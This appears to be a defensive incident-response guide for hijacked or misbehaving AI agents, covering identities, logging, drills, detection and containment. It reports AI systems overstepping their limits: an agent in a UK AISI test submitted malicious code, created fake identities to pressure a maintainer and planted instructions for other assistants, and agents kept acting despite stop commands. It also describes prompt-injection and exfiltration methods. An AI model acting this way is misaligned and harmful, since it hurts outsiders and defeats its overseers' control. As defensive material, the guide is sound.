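A shared service account is easy to set up but makes an incident harder to contain and investigate. Suppose six agents use the same account and an attacker hijacks one of them. Revoking the account stops all six. If responders leave it active to keep the other five working, the attacker keeps access too. The connected systems log all six agents under one account name, so investigators have to separate their activity before they can tell what the hijacked agent did. If an agent uses an employee's login, investigators have to separate the agent's actions from the employee's in the same way.

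If each agent has its own identity, responders can cut off one agent and leave the other five running. If each session also has its own identity, they can cut off only the hijacked session, which affects only the employee using it. Session identities also tie every logged action to a single run of the agent.

If the attacker has sent the same email to everyone, revoking 500 sessions by their individual identities could take too long, and new ones may start in the meantime. It is therefore best to issue each session's credentials under the agent's own identity, so that responders can revoke either a single session or all of the agent's access. This requires software to issue and track many short-lived credentials, and it works only if the connected systems can tell them apart. An older database that accepts one password for all users needs a gateway in front of it to do this.

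*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems with industry. It seeks public comment on whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to link its actions to the person who authorised them. These are open questions, so an organisation cannot cite the paper as a requirement for session identities.

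The paper names existing standards that could help. SPIFFE gives each piece of running software a cryptographic identity. OAuth 2.0, which many agent tools already use, issues tokens with limited permissions. SCIM creates, updates and removes identities across several systems, so responders might not have to update each one separately. The proposed project covers agents inside an organisation but not external agents from untrusted sources.

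The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The August post draws on those comments and takes the firmer position that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. NIST followed the post in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments but has no finished practice guide.

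Better identities do not prevent prompt injection, though session identities make it easier to cut off a hijacked agent afterwards. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes short-lived identities tied to evidence such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, with a fresh check before every critical operation. This check could expose altered software, but an agent hijacked by a planted email would pass it because the email changes neither the code nor the model.

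### Who may stop an agent

An inventory is of little use if the person on duty needs permission to act from someone who can't be reached. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. Brennen, who works for In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor linked to US intelligence agencies, also recommends that the response policy name who makes decisions during an incident and who is accountable for the response.

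The authority to stop the agent should depend on how disruptive stopping it would be. Stopping one session of an email assistant interrupts an employee for a few minutes, whereas waiting an hour for approval could let an attacker copy a mailbox. The analyst on duty should therefore be able to stop any session, or make the assistant read-only, without approval. Switching off the assistant for all 500 employees is more disruptive but still tolerable, so the analyst could also do that alone and tell the owner afterwards.

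Some agents need a more cautious rule. Saul warns that stopping an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on it, and that improvised containment sometimes does more damage than the attacker. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer records between databases may leave some in both and some in neither. The owner and the engineers should agree beforehand on a safe stopping point, the harm an immediate stop could cause, and who may accept that harm. The plan should also cover what happens if the approver doesn't answer. For example, it could let the analyst stop the agent after ten minutes if it is still making suspicious calls.

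Anyone with permission to stop an agent must also have the means to do it. For the email assistant, the night analyst needs access to the stop control and a phone number for each team that can revoke a credential. If the mail administrators work only office hours, the organisation must either put one of them on call or give the analyst a limited right to revoke mail tokens. That right is a target for attackers, so it should not let the analyst read mail or create tokens.

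The business owner has to plan for the time the agent is off. The two clerks listed in the inventory entry need their own access to the customer mailbox. The owner of the reminder agent needs to know that labels will stop arriving, or customers may miss their reminders without anyone noticing.

Requiring approval for risky actions can limit the damage before anyone presses the stop control. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The August post warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests approve them by reflex. The assistant might therefore ask before sending a file outside the organisation but not before applying a label. The attack on the contract-deadline email would still succeed, because it only marked a message as read.

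### Logs

A team has to decide what to log before an incident, because it cannot recover records that nobody collected. Saul finds that customers often lack prompts and responses, model version histories and traces of an agent's decisions. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend monitoring prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning and actions, as well as changes to identities and privileges. The table lists a minimum set of logs for the email assistant, based on these recommendations.

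| Event | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Session starts or ends | User, agent identity, model version, system instructions and tool descriptions | The 07:00 job starts a session for an employee |
| Agent reads material | Source, time and the text it received | The body of a marketing email |
| Agent calls a tool | Tool, arguments, credential's identifier, result and any block | The assistant marks message 4182 as read |
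| Memory changes | Old entry, new entry and the session responsible | A new instruction about a customer |
| Agent delegates work | Sub-agent, task and permissions passed on | The attachment reader opens a contract |
| Access changes | Credential issued, renewed or revoked, and by whom | The mail server renews an access token |
| Person approves an action | The request as displayed, the answer and the time | An employee allows an external message |

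Every record needs the session's identifier and a time from a synchronised clock. Otherwise, responders will struggle to match the assistant's records with the mail server's. They need both sets of records because tools can act outside the agent's own monitoring. The logs should contain an identifier for each credential but never the credential itself. According to the August post, keys and tokens often sit unprotected in logs, where a thief could collect them.

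The agent must not be able to alter the records. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access. When a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", it does both. The agencies recommend running agents in isolation, without write access to logs, and having a person review any request to delete records before it is carried out.

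In practice, the scaffolding or a gateway has to write the records for the agent. It should send them immediately to storage under a separate account that can add records but not change or delete them. A coding agent with a command line may be able to edit files on its own machine, so a gateway on a different machine is safer. But a gateway records only the calls that pass through it, which is another reason to collect the connected systems' own logs.

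How long to keep logs depends on how late the organisation might learn of an attack. Saul advises keeping them for at least the average time to detection, but the average is too short as a target because some attacks take longer to detect. With EchoLeak, about five months passed between discovery and publication, so a customer checking for earlier attacks would have needed records going back at least that far. A year is a reasonable starting point for records of tool calls, memory changes and access changes. Responders should also be able to suspend deletion as soon as they suspect an incident.

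Keeping the full context takes more storage. Suppose the 500 employees each make 20 requests a day, each request takes ten rounds, and the model reads an average of 200 kilobytes of text per round. That is 100,000 rounds and 20 gigabytes a day, or about 7.3 terabytes a year. Most of it is repetition, because each round includes the text of earlier ones. If only 20 kilobytes are new each time, storing just the new text cuts the total to about 730 gigabytes a year. The scaffolding must then record when it shortens or drops earlier text, or nobody can reconstruct what the model read.

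The privacy risk is harder to reduce. A full log of the assistant's context is a second copy of much of the organisation's mail, including messages from people who never agreed to use an agent. An attacker who gained access to it could do more harm than the original hijack. Automatic redaction helps with passwords and account numbers but may also remove part of a planted instruction. A sensible compromise is to keep the full text for 90 days in a separate encrypted store, require two people to approve access, and keep only the smaller records for the rest of the year. The organisation's privacy and records officers should approve those periods, because other laws may require longer or shorter ones.

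### Drills

A tabletop exercise tests decisions, and a live test checks whether the stop control works. IR-3, the SP 800-53 control on incident response testing, lets the organisation choose the type and frequency of tests. For the email assistant, a tabletop exercise twice a year and a live test every quarter would be reasonable, with an extra live test after any major change to the scaffolding or gateway.

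In-Q-Tel's exercises last 60 minutes and use role-play about a fictional AI system. The same length suits a drill for the email assistant. Participants should include the night analyst, a mail administrator, a privacy officer, an engineer and the business owner, since Saul stresses including engineers and business owners. They may use only the documents and contacts available at night. The facilitator introduces a new fact every ten minutes and leaves the last ten minutes for review.

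| Minute | New fact | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An employee reports at 02:00 that the assistant hid an urgent message | The analyst finds the inventory entry and opens an incident record within five minutes |
| 10 | The assistant is still making tool calls | The group names who may stop it, without calling a manager |
| 20 | The database team wants to revoke the shared key | Someone notices that the reminder agent will stop too, and names a substitute |
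| 30 | The same email is in 60 mailboxes | The group finds the logs for those sessions and suspends their deletion |
| 40 | The business owner cannot be reached, and 07:00 is approaching | The deputy makes the decision, and someone disables the scheduled job |

The facilitator should count only answers that participants can support from the plan or the inventory. If the engineer can say who controls the scheduler only from memory, the inventory has failed, because the engineer may be on holiday during a real incident. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes larger exercises that CISA ran with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Those exercises focused on sharing information between organisations, so they do not replace a local exercise.

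The team runs the live test from a dedicated test account with the same scaffolding, gateway and stop control as real users' accounts. As in the assessor's test, a script makes the tool calls in place of the model, which is also safer. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI systems to attack these controls only where unexpected actions could not harm critical systems.

The script saves a numbered draft in a test mailbox every second. It also schedules a new session for 15 minutes later and starts a sub-agent that does the same drafting in a second mailbox. Another test account runs an ordinary session at the same time. The organiser telephones the analyst without warning, ideally at night, and asks them to stop the session that is saving numbered drafts.

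The team passes if it meets all of these criteria:

- The analyst activates the stop control within five minutes of the call.
- No more than ten new drafts appear in either mailbox after that.
- The scheduled session does not start.
- The ordinary session continues without interruption.
- The log contains every draft that reached the mailboxes.
- An attempt to delete a log record with the agent's credentials fails.

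The limits of five minutes and ten drafts are examples, and an agent that makes payments would need stricter ones. Numbering the drafts makes it easy to count late calls and check the log. If the last draft before the stop is number 300 and the final draft is number 340, the session made 40 calls after the analyst tried to stop it. If the mailbox contains 340 drafts and the log only 337, the log missed three actions, and the team has to find out why before it can rely on the log in an investigation.

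## Recognising a hijacked session and classifying the incident

In a real hijack, the analyst may have only an odd tool call or a puzzled employee's report to go on, whereas in a drill the organiser identifies the session to stop. Planted instructions, a stolen token, a model's own error and a software bug can look alike at that point. Saul's abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme of the May 2026 workshop, lists prompt injection among the failures with no equivalent in traditional IT. Responders therefore need signals chosen for agents and a set order for ruling out causes.

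### Signals and the pairs that justify an alert

The logs described in the previous section can reveal five main signals. Each also has innocent causes.

| Signal | Example from the email assistant | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call unrelated to the task | Marks a message as read when the user asked only for a summary | The user's request was vague |
| A new destination | Writes to an address that the employee has never used | A new customer |
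| Reads outside the task's scope, then an outbound message | Searches the customer database, then emails an outsider | The employee asked for help with a customer's question |
| A change in call rate | Runs 200 mailbox searches in five minutes | The employee is back from holiday, or a failed call keeps repeating |
| An instruction in retrieved content | Reads an email that tells assistants to hide it | A colleague writes "please forward this to finance" |

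Most of these events are too common to justify an alert alone, but some pairs do justify one. The best pair is an instruction in retrieved content followed by a tool call that carries it out, because it links a likely cause to its effect. It is also the pair that would catch the attack on the contract-deadline email, which sent nothing outside the organisation. Out-of-scope reads followed by a message to a new destination also justify an alert, because stolen data often leaves this way. So does an unrelated tool call that contacts a new destination. A higher call rate is weaker evidence, but together with out-of-scope reads it may mean someone is copying data in bulk. Other combinations can wait for a daily review.

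Use of an agent's credential from a machine where the agent does not run justifies an alert without a second signal. So does an agent opening a decoy, such as the mailbox suggested for IR-4(13). Decoys can still produce false alarms. *AgentShield* (2026) tests a detector built on such traps with 97 ordinary tasks, each run five times without an attack. Even if none of those 485 runs had set off a trap, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate would extend to about 0.8%, or 80 false alarms in 10,000 requests. A team should therefore watch its decoys for a few weeks before letting them stop sessions automatically.

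Some false alarms are hard to avoid because the user's task and the attacker's goal start with the same action. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) describes a Slack task that required the agent to read every channel. The attacker's goal also started with reading every channel, so monitors that judged the agent's likely next steps raised false alarms. An analyst could not have told from those reads alone whether the session was hijacked and would have had to see what the agent did with the messages.

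Detectors that screen text for planted instructions differ widely in how often they raise false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures their false alarms on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, the test framework that CAISI used. A detector called ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Another, Horizon-Labs, flagged none. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of ordinary emails, so a supplier's figures for emails or web pages are a poor guide to how a detector will perform on an agent's tool outputs. A team should test a detector on its own agent's outputs and also with real attacks, because a low false-alarm rate does not show that the detector catches attacks.

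Detectors of unusual behaviour need a narrow baseline. In *Grading the Graders* (2026), a detector that compared a model's responses with an overall average wrongly flagged 92% of normal responses once the inputs became realistically varied. Comparing each response only with earlier responses to the same prompt cut that to 30%. Similarly, the call rate for a morning summary should be compared with the rates for other morning summaries. The detector also caught only 60% of attacks in which the model carried out an instruction without any trace in its output, so tool calls should be monitored as well as answers.

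### A worked example of base rates

A detector can look accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because hijacks are rare. The email assistant handles about 10,000 requests a day. Suppose attackers hijack ten of them, and one signal appears in 90% of hijacked requests and 2% of ordinary ones. A detector using that signal catches nine hijacks but also flags about 200 of the other 9,990 requests. Only nine of the roughly 209 alerts are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the team needs about 35 hours a day to check them all.

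Suppose the team also requires a second signal, which appears in 80% of hijacked requests and 2% of ordinary ones. The benefit depends on whether the two signals tend to produce false alarms on the same requests.

| Alert rule | Hijacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Both signals, with unrelated false alarms | 7.2 | 4 | 64% |
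| Both signals, with the second present in a quarter of the first's false alarms | 7.2 | 50 | 13% |

The last row is often more realistic. An employee who starts a new project will search unfamiliar records and write to new people on the same day, so out-of-scope reads and new destinations will rise together. The team should measure this overlap on a month of its own logs before it relies on a pair of signals. It should also keep the single signals for the daily review, because requiring both signals misses nearly three hijacks in ten.

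Ten hijacks a day would be a severe attack. With one a day, only about 15% of alerts would be real, even if the false alarms were unrelated. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same problem in a published monitor that uses an LLM to judge an agent's actions. Running on an open model, the monitor would raise mostly false alerts even if 2% of runs were attacks, which is 20 times the rate in the worked example. The study also finds that detectors trained on tool calls rank differently when the agent uses tools that weren't in their training data. The best detector on familiar tools may be among the worst once more than half of the calls use new ones, so a team should repeat its tests whenever it gives the agent another tool.

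### First steps that are safe before the cause is known

The analyst can take these steps whatever turns out to have happened:

- Open an incident record and suspend the deletion of logs.
- Copy the session's context, memory and tool-call log to storage that the agent cannot change.
- Pause the session or make it read-only, unless the response plan says that an interruption could cause damage.
- Block any unfamiliar destination at the gateway.
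- Telephone the employee and ask what they requested.

If the plan warns against interruption, the analyst should follow its rules on stopping points and approval. Saul also recommends working out "the cost of doing nothing" for each system in advance.

Some natural reactions are risky. Restarting the agent may destroy the context and reload a false memory entry. Deleting a suspicious email removes evidence, and forwarding it to a colleague may expose that colleague's assistant to the planted text. Asking the agent to explain itself while its tools still work gives it another chance to act.

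### Separating the four causes

Once the session is paused, responders can work through four questions. The first should be whether any credentials were stolen, because a thief can keep using them elsewhere after the session stops.

1. Did the agent make the calls? Compare the connected system's log with the gateway's. If the mail server recorded a call that the gateway did not, and the call came from an unfamiliar address, someone has probably used a stolen credential outside the session. Revoke that credential first and then find out where it leaked. Cleaning the agent's memory or mailbox will not stop the thief.
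2. Did anything the agent read ask for the action? Search the emails, documents, tool descriptions and memory entries that the model received before the suspicious call. A shared detail, such as the same outside address in an email and in the call, is strong evidence of planted instructions. Isolate the text, look for it in other sessions and check the memory before restarting the agent.
3. Can a fault in the software or its permissions explain the action? A bug often appears after a new release and recurs with harmless input, and engineers may be able to reproduce it with a script and no model. With excess permission, the agent did what the user asked, but its access was broader than its owner intended. Reverse the release or remove the permission. The search for an attacker can usually end there, although someone still has to check who saw the data.
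4. Did the agent choose the action itself? This is the likely answer if the agent made the calls, nothing it read asked for them, and the software worked as designed. The log often shows a step that advances the user's task but breaks a limit. Stop using that model version for similar tasks, restrict its tools and inform the supplier. Deleting emails and replacing keys will not prevent a repeat.

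The answer to the fourth question is reliable only if the logs are complete, because a missing record could have contained the planted text. If any of the context is missing, responders should mark the answer as provisional. If a thief used a stolen session token to instruct the running agent, the gateway will have recorded the calls as normal, so responders should check where the user's requests came from as well as where the tool calls went.

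Planted text may take effect several steps after the agent reads it. *AgentSentry* (2026) tests a method that replays each step with parts of the context masked or cleaned, to see whether the suspicious action disappears. In one example, a calendar entry contained instructions to forward the user's unread email to an attacker and delete the sent message. The agent first looked up a contact and created a calendar event, as the user had asked. The replays exposed the attacker's goal at both steps, before the agent proposed reading the unread mail. Responders who check only the last document before a suspicious call could miss the source. They should also run each replay as many times as the response procedure requires.

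An incident can have more than one cause. Anthropic describes security tests in which it told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Correcting the configuration would remove the connection, but someone would still have to examine what the model did while connected. In such cases, the incident record should list both causes and a separate remedy for each.

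### A harmful agent without a hijacker

An agent's own conduct can closely resemble an attack, as an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) showed in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were testing whether agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. They had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the conditions were unlike those of a public product. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

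The activity began on 25 July. Security staff noticed it on 28 July, when data left a test system for an unfamiliar destination through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, and before they knew the cause, they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. They reviewed all the runs over the following days.

The answers to the four questions identify the agent as the source of the attack. It made the calls itself, and no outsider had told it to attack the project. A misconfigured prompt contributed by leading some agents to conclude that they could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. The prompt does not fully explain the conduct, however, because agents also misbehaved in runs with the correct instructions.

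*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known more. The researchers edited the summary of its earlier work, resumed the task with simulated tools, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With more evidence, the model more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

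Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked despite saying, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, possibly in part because it more often suspected a test. An agent's interview answers are therefore weak evidence of why it acted or what it will do next. Its written reasoning is useful but incomplete. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs included any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems.

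### What counts as an "SI control incident"

The UK case is close to what NIST, NSA and CISA call an SI control incident in their October 2026 guidance. In such an incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise a policy, control or security measure. The operator must have set that limit to define the task or to keep people in charge. The limit can be implicit, which matters in the UK case because nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the organisation.

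"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. According to a footnote, actions resulting from an adversary's prompt injection count as instructed, as do those of a deliberately backdoored model. A hijacked session is therefore normally a cybersecurity incident rather than an SI control incident. For example, it is a cybersecurity incident if the email assistant sends out customer records because a planted email told it to, but an SI control incident if the assistant decided that sending them was the quickest way to finish a task.

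NIST, NSA and CISA also distinguish the two by role: an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The same events can be both. For example, the agent in the UK test also planted instructions for other people's coding assistants. If an assistant had obeyed them, its owner would have had a hijacked session and a cybersecurity incident, while UK AISI would still have had a control incident.

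An SI control near-miss is an occurrence that falls short of a control incident but presents a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. It would be a near-miss if the assistant, without any planted text, tried to send a customer file to an outsider and the gateway blocked the message. A planted instruction that the agent ignores would not be a near-miss, because obeying it would have counted as an instructed action. The organisation should still record it as an attempted attack.

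### When the agent exceeds the planted instruction

An incident is harder to classify if the agent goes further than the attacker asked. Suppose a planted email tells a coding agent to send one project file to an outside address, and the gateway blocks the transfer. The agent then finds an administrator's password in a configuration file, uses it to turn off the block, and sends the file, although the email did not mention the password or the block.

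All of this could reasonably be treated as instructed. The footnote covers actions "resulting from" a prompt injection, and the agent would not have touched the password without the email. Turning off the block also served the attacker's goal. The main definition supports the opposite reading, because it depends on whether anyone directed the agent to take "the action", and nobody directed it to use an administrator's password. The footnote also excludes injected actions only as the "primary cause" of a control incident, which allows for a further cause.

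It is best to classify the case as a cybersecurity incident, since an attacker started it, and to record the use of the password as a possible control incident. Responders can then test the agent in isolation with a legitimate task that runs into the same block. If it again looks for a password, the organisation has a problem that removing the email will not fix. If it stops and reports the block, the planted text probably explains more of what happened, although responders should repeat the test before relying on the result.

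### How NIST's May definitions differ

NIST had proposed a different division at the May workshop five months earlier. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented two categories. "AI under attack" covers adversaries who compromise an AI system's security, for example through prompt injection. "Misuse or malfunction" covers other harm from the use or failure of AI. A hijack is therefore a cybersecurity matter under both the May and October schemes.

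The May and October definitions differ on cases without an attacker. The May working definition requires an AI system to have "caused harm", whereas the October one requires only that an agent broke a limit. Since UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, its case might not count under the May definition but fits the October one well. The October definition is more useful during a response because staff can often see that an agent broke a limit long before they know whether anyone was harmed. However, it is too narrow to replace the May definition, since it excludes human misuse of AI and dangerous advice from chatbots.

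The May definition of an attack also might not cover a customer database that existed before the agent, even though the agent's key can open it. The definition covers only the AI system, information stored on it, and other systems that it "enabled and/or created". Responders should use the broader legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers any information system.

Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, told the same workshop that AI can be a victim or a deceiver in an incident. A hijacked assistant can be both, for example if planted text makes it send convincing false messages to colleagues. In-Q-Tel (2026) divides AI failures into intentional and unintentional ones, but responders often cannot tell at the start which kind they have. Japan AISI's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) handles this uncertainty better by defining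 an AI incident by behaviour that exceeds the risk an organisation or society will tolerate. It also notes that staff often detect an AI incident as a cybersecurity incident before analysis suggests that AI was involved. An organisation can therefore open every suspected hijack as a cybersecurity incident and change the category later if the evidence requires it.

In November, NIST (2026) issued a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and invited comments until 18 December. Teams can use its terms to name an attack, but they should record the draft's date alongside the term because the vocabulary may still change.

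### A severity scale

NIST, NSA and CISA leave a standard set of severity scores to future work, so the scale below has no official standing. It uses facts that responders can establish early. It does not depend on the cause, because sending customer records to an outsider exposes them whether an attacker or a bug was responsible.

| Factor | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Test or public data only | One person's mailbox or files | Many people's data, payments or administrator rights |
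| Reversibility | Staff can undo all the effects | Staff can undo some of the effects | Nobody can undo the main effect |

Responders add one point if the activity continues. They should treat it as continuing if any session is still running or any of its credentials still works. If they cannot answer a question, they use the higher score. A total of 2 or 3 is minor, 4 or 5 is serious, and 6 or 7 is critical.

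| Incident | Reach | Reversibility | Continues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant hides the deadline email, and the employee finds it in time | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4, serious |
| The employee finds it after the deadline | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6, critical |
| The employee finds it in time, and the assistant has no access to the customer database | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3, minor |
| The assistant sends customer records to an outsider, and a refresh token still works | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7, critical |

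The customer database raises the first score even though the agent never opened it in that incident. The score counts unused access because responders may need days to confirm what the agent read. Counting it also gives the owner a reason to remove access that the assistant rarely needs.

For a minor incident, the night analyst can finish the first steps and leave the rest until morning. A serious incident justifies calling the agent's owner and the teams that control its credentials, and a critical one also requires calling the privacy officer and senior management. Responders should rescore the incident after confirming containment and again after finishing the investigation. They should keep the earlier scores in the record so that a reviewer can judge the analyst's decisions by what was known at the time.

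## Containing the session

Once an incident is open, the analyst must decide how much of the agent to stop. Containment means stopping further harm before anyone has found or removed the cause, and it rarely requires switching everything off. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises choosing reversible measures and dealing with ongoing harm first. For an agent that misuses its tools, it suggests read-only access and human approval of high-impact actions. *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026) reports that the software company ServiceNow also favours a graduated response, based on the agent's risk, its permissions and the business processes it supports.

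### The containment ladder

The table applies this approach to the email assistant. Each rung is more disruptive than the one above it.

| Rung | What it stops | What it leaves running | Evidence it destroys | Cost to the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Require approval for each action | Changes and messages that the reviewer rejects | Reads, and the model's work between calls | None | A delay at every action, and the reviewer's time |
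| 2. Make tools read-only | Changes to mail, labels and memory | Searches of the mailbox and customer database | None | The assistant can summarise mail but not draft or label it |
| 3. Cut outbound network access | Direct transfers to outside addresses | Internal tools, including the mail server | Live outside connections | Web lookups fail, and so does a hosted model unless responders exempt it |
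| 4. Suspend the process | New calls from that process | Work already passed to other systems | Little, though open connections may time out | One employee loses the assistant for a while |
| 5. Terminate the process | New calls from that process, permanently | Work already passed to other systems | Any context or process memory not saved elsewhere | The employee's task stays half finished |
| 6. Disable every instance | All current and new sessions | Work already passed to other systems, and other agents | Unsaved data from every session, if the stop terminates them | All 500 employees lose the assistant |

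Responders can start at any step and combine several. Saul recommends drawing up a containment decision tree in advance that includes what staff can isolate without breaking production. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a playbook for the first four hours of an AI incident, advises taking the least drastic step that stops the harm. Its own sequence starts with revoking credentials, because that leaves the agent's memory intact. The playbook draws on public accounts of real incidents, but it is version 0.1 and has not been field-tested.

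People can approve each call in one session, but the whole assistant makes far too many calls for them to check. An employee who sees only "Send message?" cannot spot a hijack, so the reviewer should be a responder who knows what the employee asked for, and the approval screen should show the full call, including recipients and attachments.

Read-only tools can still leak data. If the assistant can fetch web pages, an attacker can plant text instructing it to put a customer's name in the URL it requests, and the attacker's server will record the name. Responders should therefore combine rung 2 with rung 3 whenever the agent has a web tool. Rung 3 does not stop outgoing email, because the assistant sends it through an internal mail server that can still deliver messages when the assistant's machine is blocked from the internet. Responders also need to block outgoing mail at the gateway or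 the mail server.

On Linux, `kill -STOP` suspends a process and keeps its memory intact, but any programs it started keep running. Pausing the whole container or virtual machine freezes them together and often allows a snapshot. Responders should protect the snapshot as carefully as a password file, because it may contain working keys. They should also check whether the frozen program holds a database lock, which could block other users until someone releases it.

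Customers of a hosted assistant such as Copilot may be unable to suspend a session, since the supplier runs the process. The inventory should record which containment steps are available and who can take them. None of these steps stops an attacker using a stolen token from another machine, so responders must also revoke the session's credentials.

### What survives a stopped session

Stopping the agent's process does not cancel work that other systems have already accepted. Responders should run a separate check for each kind of work that may continue.

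| What can survive | Example | Check that it has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Calls already sent | The mail server is still deleting 300 messages | Match every call in the gateway's log to a final result in the mail server's log |
| Queued jobs | An email will go out in an hour | Hold every queued item that carries the session's identifier, then confirm that none has run since |
| Sub-agents | The attachment reader is still opening files | List every session that the stopped one started, stop each one, and confirm that it makes no more calls |
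| Scheduled tasks | A new job will start a session at 03:00 | Disable the job and confirm that no session starts at 03:00 |
| Shared memory | The store of customer names contains a false address | Isolate the entries that the session wrote, then confirm that a test session cannot load them |

Once a call has been sent, responders can easily mistake a broken connection for a cancelled request. The gateway may record "no response" even though the mail server completed the request. Some software also retries failed calls automatically. If each attempt can last 60 seconds and the software retries three times, responders should watch the mail server for at least four minutes, plus any delay between attempts.

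Sub-agents may run on other machines under their own identities, so stopping the main agent may not stop them. AI Investigations also recommends looking for new accounts and keys, software the agent deployed, and webhooks, which are addresses that another service contacts automatically when a specified event occurs. A coding agent could have created any of these. An email assistant is more likely to have created a forwarding rule, which would keep sending mail to an attacker without further action by the agent.

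Making shared memory read-only prevents new false entries but does not stop other agents from loading the existing ones. Sessions that loaded a false entry before responders isolated it still have the text in their context, so the team has to find and contain all of those sessions too. Labels can have a similar effect because the reminder agent acts on whatever labels the assistant added earlier.

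The session counts as contained only when every check has passed. If the analyst suspends it at 02:10 but a sub-agent keeps running until 02:31, the containment time is 02:31.

### Why a corrective prompt is not containment

Typing "stop" or "ignore the instructions in that email" into the session may not contain the attack, because the attacker's instructions remain in the context and the model may follow them instead. The message also does not cancel queued jobs or scheduled tasks or revoke a stolen token, and it may never reach a sub-agent.

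AI Investigations describes a case in which an OpenClaw agent working on an inbox kept deleting items despite repeated stop commands, and the operator eventually had to kill the process at the machine. The playbook treats the case as a failure of control, not an attack. It is still unclear what the agent lost when its scaffolding shortened the earlier context, and the accepted explanation rests on the operator's own reconstruction. The case still shows that sending a stop command through the agent's own interface does not guarantee that the agent will stop. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos 5 also sometimes continued its attack despite an explicit instruction not to.

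AI Investigations allows responders to ask the agent to stop once, on the record, while they use other controls. The request changes the context that investigators will want to examine, so it is better to save the context first or skip the request. Even if the agent appears to stop, responders still need to run all the checks in the table.

### Whether to stop the session or capture evidence first

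Practitioners disagree about whether to terminate a hijacked session before collecting evidence. The argument for terminating at once is that attackers can steal data quickly. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* cites one security firm's finding that data theft took 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of the intrusions it investigated in 2025. Those intruders had to break in and find the data, whereas a hijacked agent may already have access to it. UK AISI still reviewed every run after its quick shutdown, so early termination need not ruin an investigation if the logs are good.

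AI Investigations argues for suspending the agent rather than killing the process, because killing it destroys the agent's context and working memory, which are often the only record of why it acted. That argument is strongest for an agent running on someone's own computer with poor logging. It is much weaker if the scaffolding has already sent the full context to separate storage.

Rozen (2026), in *AI Agent Incident Response in Cloud-Native Environments*, lists six kinds of evidence to capture before containment:

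- the prompts, with their times
- the material the agent retrieved, with its sources
- the sequence of tool calls
- the identities the agent used at each step
- any work it passed to other agents
- the model's outputs

Rozen runs ARMO, a company that sells software for recording this evidence. Rozen's own example is less strict than the list suggests. In it, a customer-service agent has paid refunds to seven unapproved addresses, and Rozen recommends immediately cutting off its access to outside systems while keeping the process and the recording running. For a document-processing job that staff can easily restart, Rozen accepts immediate termination. The choice depends on how fast the harm is happening and whether anyone can reverse it.

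Suppose the email assistant is sending one customer record a second to an outsider. If the analyst spends five minutes copying evidence before containing the session, the assistant sends another 300 records. Suspending the session in ten seconds limits the loss to ten more records and preserves the context. Terminating it just as quickly protects no more records and may destroy the context, so suspension is usually the best choice if it is available and works.

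A night analyst can use this rule:

1. If the session could do something irreversible while you copy the evidence, stop it first. Use the lowest rung that blocks the harmful action, then copy the evidence.
2. If suspicious calls continue after that, move up the ladder until they stop. Before terminating, save whatever you can in a few seconds, such as a screenshot, and record the time and who made the decision.
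3. Copy the evidence first only if the session cannot change or disclose anything important in the meantime, for example because it is idle or already has no way to send data out.
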